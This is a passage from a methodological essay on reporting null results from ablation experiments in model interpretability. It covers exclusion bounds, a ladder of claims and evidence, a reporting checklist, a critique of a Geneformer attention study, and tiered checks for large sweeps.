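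Reporting the minimum detectable effect without an interval is not enough. In one of Zhang and Yang's tests of AI judges, the minimum detectable effect was 0.144 standard deviations, but the data ruled out only effects of 0.174 or more. Zhang and Yang call 0.174 an exclusion bound because they calculated it from the data, as Ferrara did, instead of choosing it in advance. They treat a result as inconclusive if the bound is larger than any defensible margin.

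*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark of models' tendency to agree with users, set a margin of ±4.5 percentage points in advance. It calls one null result for Qwen3-4B "confirmed" because 196 test items were enough to bound the effect within that margin. A multiple-choice test of the same model could only bound the effect within ±15.2 points, so it calls that result "unresolved". Without these labels, a reader could easily have taken both results as evidence of no effect.

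*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists the minimum detectable effect for each of its experimental designs. One of these, 0.335 standard deviations, was calculated as if 195 test cases were independent, but they come from only 75 prompts. The paper acknowledges that the real figure is larger. In the worst case, where all the cases from a prompt give the same result, it would be about 0.335 × √(195/75) ≈ 0.54.

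### Matching the evidence to the claim

Huang ranks positive claims about a component on a ladder: correlation, decodability, an effect under intervention, a contribution specific to the task, and a mechanistic role. Null results need a similar ranking, because "no effect" can mean several things that require different evidence. The table below gives a proposed ranking that combines the published checklists with the failures researchers have documented. It is not an established standard.

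| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No change detected | An interval and a minimum detectable effect; proof that the ablation removed its target; a metric that the ablation could have changed |
| Total effect below a stated margin | All of the above; a margin fixed in advance; an equivalence test; the spread of effects across prompts |
| Not necessary under the tested ablations | Behaviour that survives several replacement values, at all relevant positions, from the earliest relevant layer, and on each kind of prompt |
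| Redundant with a named backup | A joint ablation that does more damage than the separate ablations added together; matched pairs that show no such excess |
| No participation found on the routes tested | Small direct and total effects; no effect in joint ablations or with suspected backups held at their intact outputs; no sign of a route through other positions or error terms; a positive control for each test |

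Calling a component redundant implies that it can perform the function, so the claim is closer to "this component matters" than to "this component does nothing."

The last claim is the hardest to support because it requires null results from several different experiments. Researchers seldom need it. In most papers that say a model "does not use" a component, the argument would work just as well if the component had a small total effect.

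### What to report

Under the proposed standard, a report of a null result would state:

- The component, layers and token positions, because a copy elsewhere can survive a local ablation.
- The replacement value and the inputs it came from, because mean ablation preserves whatever those inputs have in common.
- Proof that the ablation removed the target, including a refitted probe if the target is a variable, because faulty code also produces null results.
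- Whether the run kept or dropped the dictionary's error terms, because they may carry the same concept as the ablated feature.
- The metric, its value in the intact model, its limits and the layer where the experimenter reads it, because an ablation cannot move a saturated score or change anything computed earlier.
- The positive control and the matched controls, with the size of each effect, because they show what the method can detect and how much damage an ordinary ablation does.
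- The interval, the margin and when the researcher chose it, because a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any result look negligible.
- The joint ablations tried, because a backup may hide the effect of a single ablation.
- The prompts covered, the number of independent ones and any filtering, because a component can be idle on one kind of prompt and essential on another.

The choice of layer alone can produce a null result. Reblitz-Richardson removed the harmful content of requests from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured the change in its internal refusal signal. Removing it at layer 8, 12 or 14 lowered the signal by 0.11 to 0.20, but removing it at layer 16 lowered the signal by only 0.014, apparently because the model had already computed whether to refuse by then. A researcher who tested only layer 16 could have concluded that harmful content doesn't affect refusal.

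The number of matched controls also limits how small the p-value can be. If none of N random ablations does as much damage as the real one, the p-value reaches its minimum of 1/(N + 1). Jiang used 500 random directions, which allows a p-value as low as 0.002. With a single random set, it cannot fall below 0.5.

### Rewriting a weak sentence

Consider the sentence "Ablating head X had no effect, so the model does not use it." It treats a failure to detect a change as proof of zero effect, and then treats zero effect as proof that the head does not participate. A more defensible version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

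> Replacing head 7.3's output at every token position with its output on other prompts lowered the logit margin by 0.02 (90% interval −0.03 to 0.07, 400 independent prompts), from an intact value of 3.10. This interval lies within the equivalence bounds of ±0.15 set before the experiment. The same procedure lowered the margin by 1.90 for a head known to matter, and by 0.04 on average for the other heads in layer 7. Head 7.3's direct effect was 0.90, so later components offset nearly all of it. The head's average total effect on this task is negligible, but the head may still take part in the computation.

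The direct effect rules out the original conclusion. If it had been 0.01, the head could still have influenced the answer through later components, but there would have been less reason to suspect compensation. An abstract has no room for all this detail, but it could still give the bound by saying that ablating head 7.3 changed the average logit margin by less than 0.15 on these prompts.

### A published null in detail

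One unusually thorough null result concerns Geneformer, a model that takes the gene activity of single cells as input. Some researchers had hoped that its attention weights would reveal which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this against 280 experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene and recorded which others changed. For each experiment, the other genes were ranked by the attention between them and the suppressed gene. The score is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

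Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. The highest-ranked heads are the "regulatory" heads in the table.

| Ablation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5, 10, 20 or 50 regulatory heads set to zero | 0.704, 0.704, 0.703, 0.701 |
| Attention made uniform in the top 5 or 10 regulatory heads | 0.704, 0.703 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 set to zero | 0.704 |
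| MLP layer 15, or layers 13 to 15, set to zero | 0.704, 0.704 |
| MLP layer 8 set to zero | 0.699 |
| 20 random heads set to zero | 0.697 |

The study's strengths include its three kinds of intervention, its random controls, and its confirmation that the uniform-attention and MLP interventions changed the model's internal states. The published figures also allow a rough bound on the effect. Ablating the top 50 heads lowered the score by 0.0021, with a standardised effect of 0.08, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.026 across the 280 experiments. If we treat the experiments as independent, the standard error is about 0.0016 and the 95% interval for the loss runs from roughly −0.001 to 0.005. The data would then rule out a loss of more than about 2.5% of the model's advantage over guessing.

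This supports the claim that ablating these heads has a small total effect on this particular score, although the bound comes from the data, not from a margin chosen in advance. A margin would also have helped readers interpret the uniform-attention result for the top five heads, which is described as no effect in the text but marked as a significant drop of 0.0004 in the paper's list of tests. Both descriptions are reasonable if a drop that small doesn't matter.

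The results for the later layers are less informative. Ablating all of layer 14's heads, MLP layer 15, or MLP layers 13 to 15 changed the score by exactly 0.0000, which is suspicious for interventions that remove entire layers. The score probably comes from the attention weights in layer 13, since the baseline of 0.704 is also the score that the study gives for that layer. If so, these three ablations could not have changed the score, because they all act after those weights are computed. The result for MLP layer 8 fits this explanation, since that layer runs earlier and ablating it lowered the score. Checking that an ablation changes the model's internal states would not reveal the problem, because the states that change come after the point where the score is read.

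The same problem may affect Kendiukhov's conclusion that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. Attention matches the regulatory database best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come after layer 13, while the random heads come from all layers. Random heads from the same layers, like those in Huang's study, would be a fairer control. Ablating 10, 20 and 50 random heads lowered the score by 0.0029, 0.0071 and 0.0002, respectively. More random sets would also help, because the damage seems to depend heavily on which heads are in the set.

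The regulatory heads do seem to matter to the model's output, because making attention uniform in them changed the logits 23 times as much as doing so in an equal number of random heads. The null result therefore applies to a score that Kendiukhov derived from the attention weights, not to the model's predictions. Much of that score may also have little to do with regulation. Ranking genes only by how much their activity varies scores 0.881, far better than attention, and adding attention to a prediction based on such simple properties changed the prediction's score by −0.0004.

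Kendiukhov interprets the ablations as evidence of "distributed redundancy", but that would require a group of components that does more damage when removed together than when removed separately. The largest drop from any ablation in the study was 0.0071, so the study never identified such a group. In later joint ablations of Geneformer features, Kendiukhov found almost no sign of hidden backups either. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the first study has no decisive positive control.

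The ablations therefore do not show that the regulatory heads are redundant or play no part in the model's computation. The study's main conclusion, that attention adds nothing to simple gene statistics when predicting these experiments, is better supported because it doesn't depend on the ablations.

### Can a claim of participation ever fail?

A sceptic might object that these standards make it impossible to refute a claim that a component participates, because someone could always attribute a null result to a surviving copy or a hidden backup.

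But each of these explanations can be tested. If a copy survived at another token position, starting the ablation before the model made the copy should change the answer. If a backup took over, ablating it too should do extra damage. Anyone who offers such an explanation should run the corresponding test, and drop the explanation if the test shows no effect and its positive control works. Lin and Liu ask authors to state what finding would count against each of their assumptions. Stating this before the ablation would also stop researchers from looking for backups only when a null result contradicts their belief that a component matters.

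A claim that a component participates also needs positive evidence, from a test that an idle component would fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics of a test that is too easy to pass. Simplified models of physical systems are commonly required to predict their own future states. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly, and it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite containing no information about them. It failed a second test every time, which checked whether the model preserved measurements chosen beforehand.

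Showing that a component is active, or that a probe can read the answer from it, is similarly weak evidence, because a component the model does not use could pass either test. Stronger evidence would be that the component has a larger direct effect than matched components, or that ablating it lowers the score when its backups cannot compensate.

The last claim in the table covers only the routes tested, because no finite set of tests can exclude a route that nobody has thought of. But that possibility alone is a poor reason to believe that another route exists. If a component has no effect in any of these tests and the positive controls work, the best provisional conclusion is that the model doesn't use it on these inputs.

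### When a small total effect is all that matters

Someone who wants to prune a model to make it smaller or faster may not care whether the removed parts participate, and can reasonably object to the full standard. For pruning, it is enough to show that the total effect is below a margin, which can be the amount of accuracy the user is willing to lose.

However, the test has to remove everything the user plans to remove at once, because removals that each look harmless can together badly damage a model, as they did with MambaVision's attention blocks. The test prompts should also resemble the inputs that the pruned model will receive. Huang cites a finding by Michel and colleagues that many heads can be pruned without hurting overall performance, but warns that those heads may still contribute to a particular task.

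Participation matters for some practical purposes. A monitor that reads a component's activations works only if the component carries the relevant information while the model runs normally. Ablation tests whether the model can perform the task without the component, so a null result is not a good reason to stop monitoring it.

### Cheaper checks for large sweeps

Running every check on every component would take too much compute, mainly because the number of possible joint ablations grows quickly with the size of the model.

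Some of the most useful checks take very little computation. Huang built 1,000 random control sets by resampling effects already measured for single heads, so the controls needed no extra model runs. The full set of experiments on GPT-2 small, with 200 examples per task, took 199 seconds on one ordinary processor. Reblitz-Richardson recommends saving the result for every prompt so that researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect later without rerunning the model. The tests that confirm an ablation removes the right thing need to run only once per model and code version.

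A broad sweep can also save time by testing each component less thoroughly. Kendiukhov reports that an earlier sweep of 30 Geneformer features took 7.5 hours, using 200 cells and 12 later layers. A sweep of all 4,065 active features in one layer took 17.7 hours, using 20 cells and three later layers. The time per feature fell from 15 minutes to about 16 seconds.

The broad sweep was worthwhile because eight of the 20 features with the most downstream effects had no biological label, and the earlier sweep had tested only labeled features. Another eight of the 4,065 features had no downstream effect that met the study's threshold. This doesn't show that those eight are irrelevant, since the sweep used only 20 cells and counted only fairly large effects. They would be good candidates for a closer test.

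Exploratory work could therefore use three tiers of checks, with the wording of each claim limited to what its tier supports.

| Tier | Components covered | Checks | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | All of them | Tested code, a metric that can change, resampled controls, one minimum detectable effect for the sweep | "Not detected in this screen" |
| Follow-up | Those a paper names as unimportant, plus a random sample of the other nulls | Real ablations instead of gradient estimates, a second replacement value, all token positions, matched controls, a margin | "Total effect below the stated margin" |
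| Full | Those whose lack of participation matters to the conclusion | Joint ablations, backups held at their intact outputs, refitted probes, error terms | "No participation found on the routes tested" |

The random sample in the second tier helps estimate how many effects the first tier missed. Suppose a screen finds no effect for 3,000 components, and a researcher follows up 60 of them chosen at random. If none of the 60 has an effect above the margin, then by the rule for zero counts, fewer than about 5% (3/60) of the 3,000 have such an effect, with 95% confidence. That could still be up to 150 components, and the follow-up tests might also have missed some effects. If three of the 60 have effects above the margin, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 150, and the paper should report that figure instead of describing all 3,000 as unimportant.
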